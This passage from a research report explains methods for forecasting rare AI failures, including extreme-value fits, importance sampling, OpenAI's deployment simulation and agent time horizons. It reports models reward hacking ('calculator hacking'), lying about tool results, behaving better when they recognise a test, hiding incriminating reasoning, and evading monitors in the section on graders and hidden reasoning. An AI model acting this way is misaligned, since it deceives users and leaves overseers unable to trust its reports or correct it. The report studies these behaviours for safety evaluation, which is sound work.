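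The choice of threshold could also create a false result. At one of five thresholds, two models seemed to differ by 0.14, but the difference did not persist at neighbouring thresholds. Zhou therefore proposes five checks before claiming that two models' tails differ in shape. The models must have similar averages and a similar average among their worst 10% of ratings. There must be enough ratings above the threshold, the curve must fit them, and the estimate must stay stable when the threshold moves.

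Much of this does not apply to the Anthropic method. Jones and colleagues assume that ξ is zero instead of estimating it, so they cannot mistake noise for a difference in shape. Their score also has no upper limit, so scores do not bunch near 1. Zhou's estimates after the conversion give the straight line some support, though they describe the toxicity of finished texts, not the probability that a query produces them.

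The warning about sample size applies here, because ten scores can fall close to a straight line even when the tail is curved. In the worked example, the curve through the same two points would give the one-in-100,000 query a probability of 5% if ξ were 0.1 instead of zero, and 1% if ξ were −0.1. An analyst would need at least 100 extreme scores to estimate ξ with a standard error of 0.1. Moving the threshold is an easier check. If the forecast changes greatly when the analyst fits the top twenty scores instead of the top ten, the tail is probably curved.

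### Queries missing from the test

A stable, straight line can still give a bad forecast if the deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a kind of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million prompts and makes a model comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The ten highest scores in such a test would then come from other kinds of prompt.

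They tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real users' prompts. The unwanted behaviour was a response that begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. It was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude for one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error.

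In the original experiments, by contrast, the forecasts were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum explain how both errors can occur. The fitting procedure treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as the score that about one query in 1,000 exceeds. On a logarithmic scale, its true rarity is on average closer to one in 1,800, so the score seems to rise faster with the number of queries than it does. This raises the forecasts for every model. Rare kinds of query lower them, and so does a tail that curves upward. A language model wrote the original queries for each question from a single set of instructions, whereas real users' prompts are more varied, which may be why the forecasts on WildChat were more often too low.

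### Importance sampling

Instead of extrapolating to failures that never occurred in the test, an analyst can make failures common and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. The analyst draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves often, and gives each answer x the weight

w(x) = P(x)/R(x),

where P(x) is the probability of that answer under the original model and R(x) its probability under the altered one. The estimated failure probability is

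(1/k) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ),

where k is the number of answers and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. Hospital analysts use the same kind of weight to adjust a prediction model's accuracy for a change in the mix of patients.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives it half the time. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0002. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 10⁻⁴. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

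Angell and colleagues built the altered model by comparing a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finding a pattern associated with refusing, and partly suppressing it. If the altered model differs too much from the original, a few answers get very large weights and the estimate becomes erratic. To limit this, the researchers mixed the two models' token probabilities, or let the altered model write only the beginning of each answer, and used a tenth of the requests to choose the best combination.

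Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. The comparison left out requests with no harmful answers among the 10,000 ordinary ones, and a request with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 90% chance of being left out. It therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of much smaller estimates, such as the 5 in a trillion they report for one request to the model Phi-4.

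Small changes in wording greatly affected the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the riskiest paraphrase raised the estimated probability from about one in 8 million to 28%. A developer who tested only the original wording would have missed this risk.

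They also accurately forecast the worst case among 70% of these paraphrases from the estimates for the other 30%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so different wordings of the same request could be in both sets. The forecast set was also only 2.3 times as large as the tested set, so this was far easier than extrapolating from 1,000 queries to 100,000.

Importance sampling works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose that the original model in the example also gives a second kind of harmful answer, with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and that the altered model gives it only once in 100,000 answers. The true failure probability is then 4 × 10⁻⁴. In 99.5% of experiments with 500 answers, the second kind never appears and the estimate stays near 10⁻⁴. In the rest it usually appears once, with a weight of 30, and the estimate jumps to 6%. The estimates are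 correct on average, but nearly all of them are about a quarter of the true value. The analyst can't detect this error from the sample, and so has to guess in advance what kinds of failure the original model produces.

The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. It counts only the failures that a second model classifies as harmful.

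### Extrapolating from internal activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for a method that would work even when nobody can find an input that causes the failure. They studied three very small language models that always chose their most probable next token, and tried to estimate how often a random input would make the model choose a particular unlikely token. The inputs were eight types of random token strings, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal characters.

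This set-up let the researchers check the estimates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. They selected tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs. One sampled individual input tokens more often if they pushed the model towards the target output. The other changed an input one token at a time in a random walk, so it could also find tokens that have this effect only in combination. If either method finds no input that produces the target, its estimate is usually zero.

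Activation extrapolation doesn't need such an input. It uses the activations, the numbers that a network calculates on the way to its output. The main version splits each input's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It then combines the a from every input with the b from every other and counts how many combinations would produce the target. In this way, 65,536 real inputs give 4.3 billion artificial combinations.

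Suppose the target appears only when a and b both take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. A sample of 65,536 inputs should contain six or seven examples of each. If a and b are independent, the unusual values occur together once in 100 million inputs, so the sample will almost certainly contain no such case, but the artificial combinations will include about 43. The result depends on independence, which the flight-software researchers found hard to justify for separate programs. Even uncorrelated quantities can take extreme values together more or less often than independent ones would.

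Importance sampling was more accurate overall than activation extrapolation in these tests, and both did better than ordinary sampling. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, because their measure of error is undefined when an estimate is zero. They chose the adjustment using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) replaced this measure with one that gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero. They report that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate them. The better method therefore depends on the purpose. An auditor looking for catastrophic risks may accept overestimates, but a developer with limited time to investigate alarms may not.

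### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that works in steps instead of assuming independence. It starts with a sample of activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target. It then makes random variations of these and keeps the closest again, repeating until some produce the target. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept at each step and the share of the final group that produces the target. If an analyst keeps the top 10% three times and finds that 30% of the final group produce the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

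Under a score that penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, the new method was more accurate than the best earlier one in two of the three small models and about equal in the third. Under a score that penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method of combining activations could do better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. The new method still needs an assumption about which activations are typical, since random variations of real activations may not correspond to any real input.

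In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to prompts, so an analyst only needs to send prompts and read the responses. They tested ten open-weight models for responses that were far too long or repetitive, and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for excessive length. They could make an estimate from as few as 200 responses.

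To calculate a probability, Eshra and colleagues first had to define how likely each prompt was. They generated prompts by using another language model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, and the estimates varied with the model they used for this. They therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models under controlled conditions. The results do not estimate how often users will see such responses.

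Working in stages removes the need to guess in advance which prompts cause failures, but it requires a measure that rises gradually as failure approaches. Response length is such a measure, since a very long response is an extreme case of a fairly long one. If a model reveals a secret only in response to one exact phrase, no intermediate stage leads towards that phrase, and the method is no more likely to find it than ordinary sampling.

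### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecasting method can't solve the problem of missing queries. If a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecast based on the common inputs will be accurate. They propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and use the Anthropic method to forecast the highest deployment scores from the test scores. They then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

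In the main experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters was told never to reveal a password. Most prompts were moderately strong attempts to extract it, but about one in 300 was much stronger. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no strong attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of nearly eight. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

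The benefit was less clear when they trained an agent to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the agent simply to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. The new training did better only after a further statistical correction to the forecasts, with a reduction by a factor of 52 compared with 26.

Making failures predictable can also make them more common. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained the password model without their main safeguard and with a fixed split between test and deployment sets, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing a new password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Their main method therefore blocks adjustments that would directly raise a risk score. A gentler version, for developers who want to change the model as little as possible, penalises any score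 that rises above its original value. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 for passwords and 3.2 for the toxic WildChat prompts, where the forecast improved in 33 of 40 new sets.

In the first training runs on WildChat, the models stopped giving normal replies. Later runs, which used the gentler version and penalised changes to the first word of the reply, avoided this. Training on a risk score can also make it a worse measure of risk. The score for the password model covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have lowered it by revealing the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

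The most demanding part of the method is training, which requires risk scores for sets of inputs as large as the deployment that the developer wants to forecast. A developer who could compute those scores for a billion queries would have little need to extrapolate, so the method makes most sense when many later forecasts can reuse the same training. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new examples of the kinds of input used in training, and on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their results are therefore not evidence that the forecasts would be accurate for a kind of attack left out of training.

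## ChatGPT: misbehaviour rates forecast before release and checked afterwards

Test queries written by a language model may differ from what users will ask. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses records of real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. After releasing the model, OpenAI can count how often it misbehaves and check the forecast.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

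In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use a method called deployment simulation. They take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after each sampled message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to a list of known kinds. Another language model grades every reply against the list. The share of replies it flags for harassment, for example, is the forecast rate of harassment. The researchers then freeze the forecast and the grading instructions. After the release, they use the same instructions to grade a sample of the new model's real replies.

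If r(X→Y) is the rate of some misbehaviour when model X answers messages from model Y's conversations, and r(X) is the rate when model X is in real use, the forecast for GPT-5.4 from GPT-5.2's conversations assumes that

r(5.4) ≈ r(5.4→5.2).

Each update replaces the model under study, but the messages users sent to the old model are still a good guide to what they will send to the new one.

For GPT-5.4, the list had 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment and extremist propaganda. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The data, and therefore the forecasts, covered only users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts, temporary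 chats and conversations with attached files.

Williams and colleagues made the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast.

### Will a misbehaviour become more or less common?

OpenAI's existing test for comparing models, Challenging Prompts, uses real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved and covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these kinds of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

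Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Only 4 of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, the release with blind forecasts, and the simulation was right in all four of them and Challenging Prompts in two.

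Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is easier than predicting the rate itself, because the researchers compare simulated rates for the older and newer models, and some of the bias cancels out. In the simulations, harassment fell from 34.2 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1 to 29.2 with GPT-5.2. The real rate was about twice as high but also fell, from 70.4 to 56.0.

### Comparison with the previous model's rates

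In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that forecasts differed from the observed rates by a median factor of 1.5, either too high or too low. If a misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

A forecaster could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The table compares the two methods for seven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, in cases per 100,000 replies.

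| Misbehaviour | Simulation forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its median error for GPT-5.4 was about 1.5, but assuming GPT-5.2's rates also gave a median error of about 1.5.

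For the formal test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. They averaged the difference between the two methods' scores over the 20 kinds. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. They therefore tried all 2²⁰ combinations of plus and minus signs, about a million, and 66% of them favoured the simulation at least as much as the real results did (p = 0.66). The test gave no evidence that the simulation was the better method.

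This score depends mostly on the common kinds of misbehaviour. Leaving out just the fabricated facts category would have given the simulation the better average, while the 3.5-fold error on extremism hardly affects the average. The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasts of the rarest kinds.

OpenAI emphasises the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate for 8 of these, but for only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and looking only at those that did favours the simulation, because the old rate is then wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 by definition. The simulation's advantage is that it can forecast a large change, which the old rates cannot do. For example, the old rate of lying about tools was 65 per 100,000 replies, the simulation forecast 198, and the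 observed rate was 207.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Afterwards they found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been, and the other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. The table gives the p-values at each stage, where a small value is evidence that the simulation was better.

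| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts is thus suggestive at best. Williams and colleagues say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

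Challenging Prompts needed an extra step to produce a rate, because nothing like a chip's acceleration factor converts failures on hard prompts into failures in ordinary use. The researchers assumed that

log q = α log x + β,

where x is the share of challenging prompts that a model fails and q is its rate of misbehaviour in real use. They fitted α and β separately for each kind of misbehaviour, using only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the formula turned this into a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 11.4, and the simulation's forecast was 12.0.

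### The calculator-hacking forecast

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as though it had searched for information. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly in training without doing what the trainers wanted. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI identified no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, so the audit could have given a warning before the actual release.

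The method did much worse for GPT-5.4. It implied that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Chance can't explain a miss of this size. If the simulation used about 200,000 conversations, the forecast was based on about three cases, and the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000.

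To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release. This splits the error into two factors:

r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)].

The first factor compares real replies with simulated replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures how unrealistic the simulation is. The second measures how much the conversations changed between the two releases. The change in conversations accounted for a factor of at most about 2.5 for every kind of misbehaviour, so the unrealistic simulation must account for a factor of at least 8 for calculator hacking.

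Williams and colleagues suspect that the errors arose mainly because their software for generating replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have since fixed this problem. Tools may also cause errors, because a web search repeated months later may return different results.

The bias evidently varies from one model to the next, so correcting a forecast by the previous model's error does not reliably improve it. The correction works well for harassment. GPT-5.2's real harassment rate was 1.49 times its simulated rate, and multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by 1.49 raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the observed 63.4. Across all nine kinds of disallowed content in the Challenging Prompts comparison, however, the same correction brings four forecasts closer to the observed rates and moves four further away.

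The small effect of changing conversations is encouraging, but it was measured across successive models in the same product. A new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask for. Even within one release, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week than between releases, although OpenAI was also updating the model's instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

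### Models that recognise a test

A safety test can also underestimate misbehaviour because the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than usual. Suppose a model lies in 1% of ordinary conversations but in only 0.1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 99% of the test conversations, the test will show a rate of about 0.11%, which is about nine times too low, and adding more test conversations won't correct the error.

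Williams and colleagues checked for this by asking GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests. GPT-5.2 could often recognise the traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for evaluations mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

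The researchers also looked for cases where GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it. They searched its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Such reasoning appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, and 62% to 76% of the conversations in two groups of alignment tests.

It is therefore unlikely that much of the error in these forecasts arose because the models recognised they were being tested. The check is incomplete, though, because it used GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. In a real forecast, an older model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and a new model might detect that they are not its own.

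### Misbehaviour too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure misbehaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. If the sample contained no cases, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence limit at 1.5 per 100,000, which is higher than the rate simulated for extremism.

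New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common than this for the audit to find them, because nobody knows in advance what to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They then calculated how common a kind must be to appear that often in almost every sample. For samples of 700,000 conversations, the rate is about one in 35,000. A kind that common would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples.

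The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. If the audit is as sensitive as assumed, this rules out any new kind more common than one in 35,000 messages. In a service with 100 million messages a day, a kind just below that limit would still occur nearly 2,900 times a day. The evidence that the audit is sensitive enough comes from a single, fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking.

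For a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of at least one case in a simulation of a million is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen once a day on average in a service with 10 million conversations a day, yet more than nine in ten simulations would miss it. A simulation would need 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that favours risky conversations. That would not help if the failure depended on a new tool, since none of the old conversations would involve that tool.

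### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because ChatGPT's conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tested whether a public collection could replace them. They used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

Forecasts made by replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent private conversations. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonest kinds of misbehaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could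 be due to chance.

A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covered five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though they predate the model by more than a year. Across all models and kinds of misbehaviour, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

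Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest. WildChat contains few such tasks. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote no more than two messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This doesn't show that WildChat can forecast high-stakes failures because, as Sheahan and Carroll point out, both rankings may mainly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. The comparison also included no real-world rates from companies other than OpenAI, so it could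 not test whether WildChat forecasts work as well for their models as for OpenAI's.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and runs commands. A single coding task can involve hundreds of these actions, and the result of each depends on the computer's state at the time. The tester can't give an unreleased model access to live systems, because it might do the damage the test is meant to forecast.

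Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' results. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four sources, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 also ran the simulator, and a model may be poor at spotting its own mistakes. The rates of misbehaviour are more useful evidence for a forecaster. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself,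 these rates were close to the real ones.

OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports published with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in the simulation on employees' coding tasks, though nearly all the misbehaviour was minor. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, misbehaviour reached level 3 in about 0.01% of tasks with either model and never reached level 4.

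For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported a greater tendency to go beyond what the user intended. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the highest rate in the simulation as about 0.25% of employees' coding tasks, or one in 400. OpenAI publishes a system card when it releases a model, so readers can check the forecasts only if the company later reports what happened.

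### Grader errors and hidden reasoning

The check after release compares two sets of grades, so if the grader makes the same mistakes in both, the forecast can look accurate even though both rates are wrong. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 80% of these cases but also flags one harmless reply in 10,000. It will flag about 14 replies per 100,000, and 10 of those will be harmless. If a new model misbehaves twice as often, the flagged rate will rise only from 14 to 18, so a simulation could forecast the flagged rate exactly without revealing that misbehaviour had doubled.

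Mistakes that affect the two models differently are harder to allow for. In the GPT-5.5 simulation on ChatGPT conversations, the grader flagged more fabricated facts than it did for GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that part of the increase was false, because the software that removes personal details can lead the grader to flag innocent replies, possibly more often for one model than the other.

The grader for coding tasks also has trouble with unfamiliar misbehaviour. OpenAI tested it ten times on each of 21 real cases that people had rated at severity 3, and it gave them severity 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the grader's instructions, to simulate a kind nobody had anticipated. The grader still gave 95% of the serious cases at least severity 2, but it gave fewer than half severity 3. Since people mainly review cases at severity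 3 or above, most serious cases of a new kind might never reach a reviewer.

Many of the grades also depend on the model's chain of thought. For example, OpenAI counts a claim as a fabricated fact only if the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. If the model stops indicating this in its reasoning, the measured rate will fall even if the model deceives users as often as before.

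OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on employees' coding tasks in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol. This forecast is harder to interpret because the grader judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI also acknowledges there that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

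Suppose Sol misbehaves seriously 100 times and the grader catches every case. The grader would then flag Astra 47 times. If it caught only half of Astra's cases, the true number would be 94, and almost all of the apparent improvement would be due to missed cases. Nothing in the simulation shows that the grader misses that many, and Astra also did better in tests that score a model's actions. But grading Astra's real conversations in the same way after release could not show whether the improvement is real, because the grader would miss the same kinds of cases again.

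## AI agents: long tasks, joint failures and new kinds of failure

OpenAI's simulations estimate what share of an agent's coding tasks contain misbehaviour, but not how that share grows with the length of the task. An agent that works alone for hours has more chances to go wrong than one that works for minutes. A company may also run thousands of copies at once, and one fault can affect them all.

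### A half-life for agents

METR, a research organisation, tests agents on tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person from a second to more than 20 hours. This human time is the measure of exposure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve of success rate against task length for each model. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts a 50% success rate.

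The simplest explanation of such a curve is a constant hazard, as Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt. A task twice as long has twice as many steps, so

P(success) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h · log₂(1/0.8), or about a third of h.

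Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit this constant-hazard rule. METR put its 50% horizon at 289 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, but METR put it at 27. The 50% horizon was therefore nearly 11 times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times for the earlier models studied by Kwa and colleagues.

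The Weibull curve that described transformers can match both horizons, with task length in place of age. Its shape β must satisfy

(289/27)^β = ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.11,

which gives β ≈ 0.48. Because this is below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer, by 30% with each doubling. The two curves agree at 289 minutes but differ enormously on short tasks. With a constant hazard, the agent would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 4 minutes. With the Weibull, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 2.5 seconds.

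Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves directly to METR's results and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. The shape parameter for people who attempted the same tasks was 0.37. Hamilton interprets this to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task, and that this is even more true of people. Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard because of this result, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

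### Easy and hard tasks

The overall hazard can fall even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose that 30% of tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and 70% are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The hazard is constant within each group, and the overall success rate on tasks of t minutes is

0.3 · 2^(−t/20) + 0.7 · 2^(−t/600).

This gives a success rate of 80% on 27-minute tasks and 50% on 289-minute tasks, as METR reported. The agent fails nearly all the hard tasks once they last a few hours, so making tasks even longer lowers its success rate only on the easy ones.

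The table compares this mixture with the constant hazard, the Weibull and the logistic curve that METR uses. All but the constant hazard match both reported horizons. The last column shows how long it would take to get from 50% to 99% reliability on tasks of a given length if every horizon doubled every 4.3 months. That doubling time comes from *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026).

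| Curve | 99% horizon | Success on 40-hour tasks | Months from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4 minutes | 0.3% | 26 |
| Easy and hard tasks | 54 seconds | 4% | 36 |
| Logistic | 7 seconds | 22% | 49 |
| Weibull | 2.5 seconds | 15% | 55 |

We can't tell from METR's data which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. He estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR has 228. By the rule of three, even showing 99% reliability at a single task length would take about 300 different tasks without a failure.

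The explanation also matters for how a company uses its agents. Suppose it splits a 289-minute task into ten equal parts and gives each to a fresh agent, and all ten must succeed. If the hazard really falls as an agent works, every fresh agent starts again at the high initial hazard. Under the Weibull model, each part has a 79% chance of success and the whole task has a 10% chance. If the hazard is constant and tasks merely differ in difficulty, splitting the task leaves its chance of success at 50%.

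### Evidence from repeated attempts

A success curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's cannot show that the hazard falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of constant hazards can always produce the same logistic curve, and so can a mixture of tasks in which the hazard rises.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If a task of length t has a constant hazard λ, one attempt succeeds with probability e^(−λt) and two attempts both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. This holds for any λ, and therefore for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. So if hazards are constant within tasks, agents should succeed on both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as they succeed on a single attempt at a two-hour task. The task length that gives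 this same single-attempt success rate is more than two hours if the hazard falls during a task, and less than two hours if it rises.

Agents tend to succeed at a task every time or fail every time. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's estimate of the task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time, which averaged 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Constant hazards would make it four times shorter, so this suggests that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Hamilton's interpretation.

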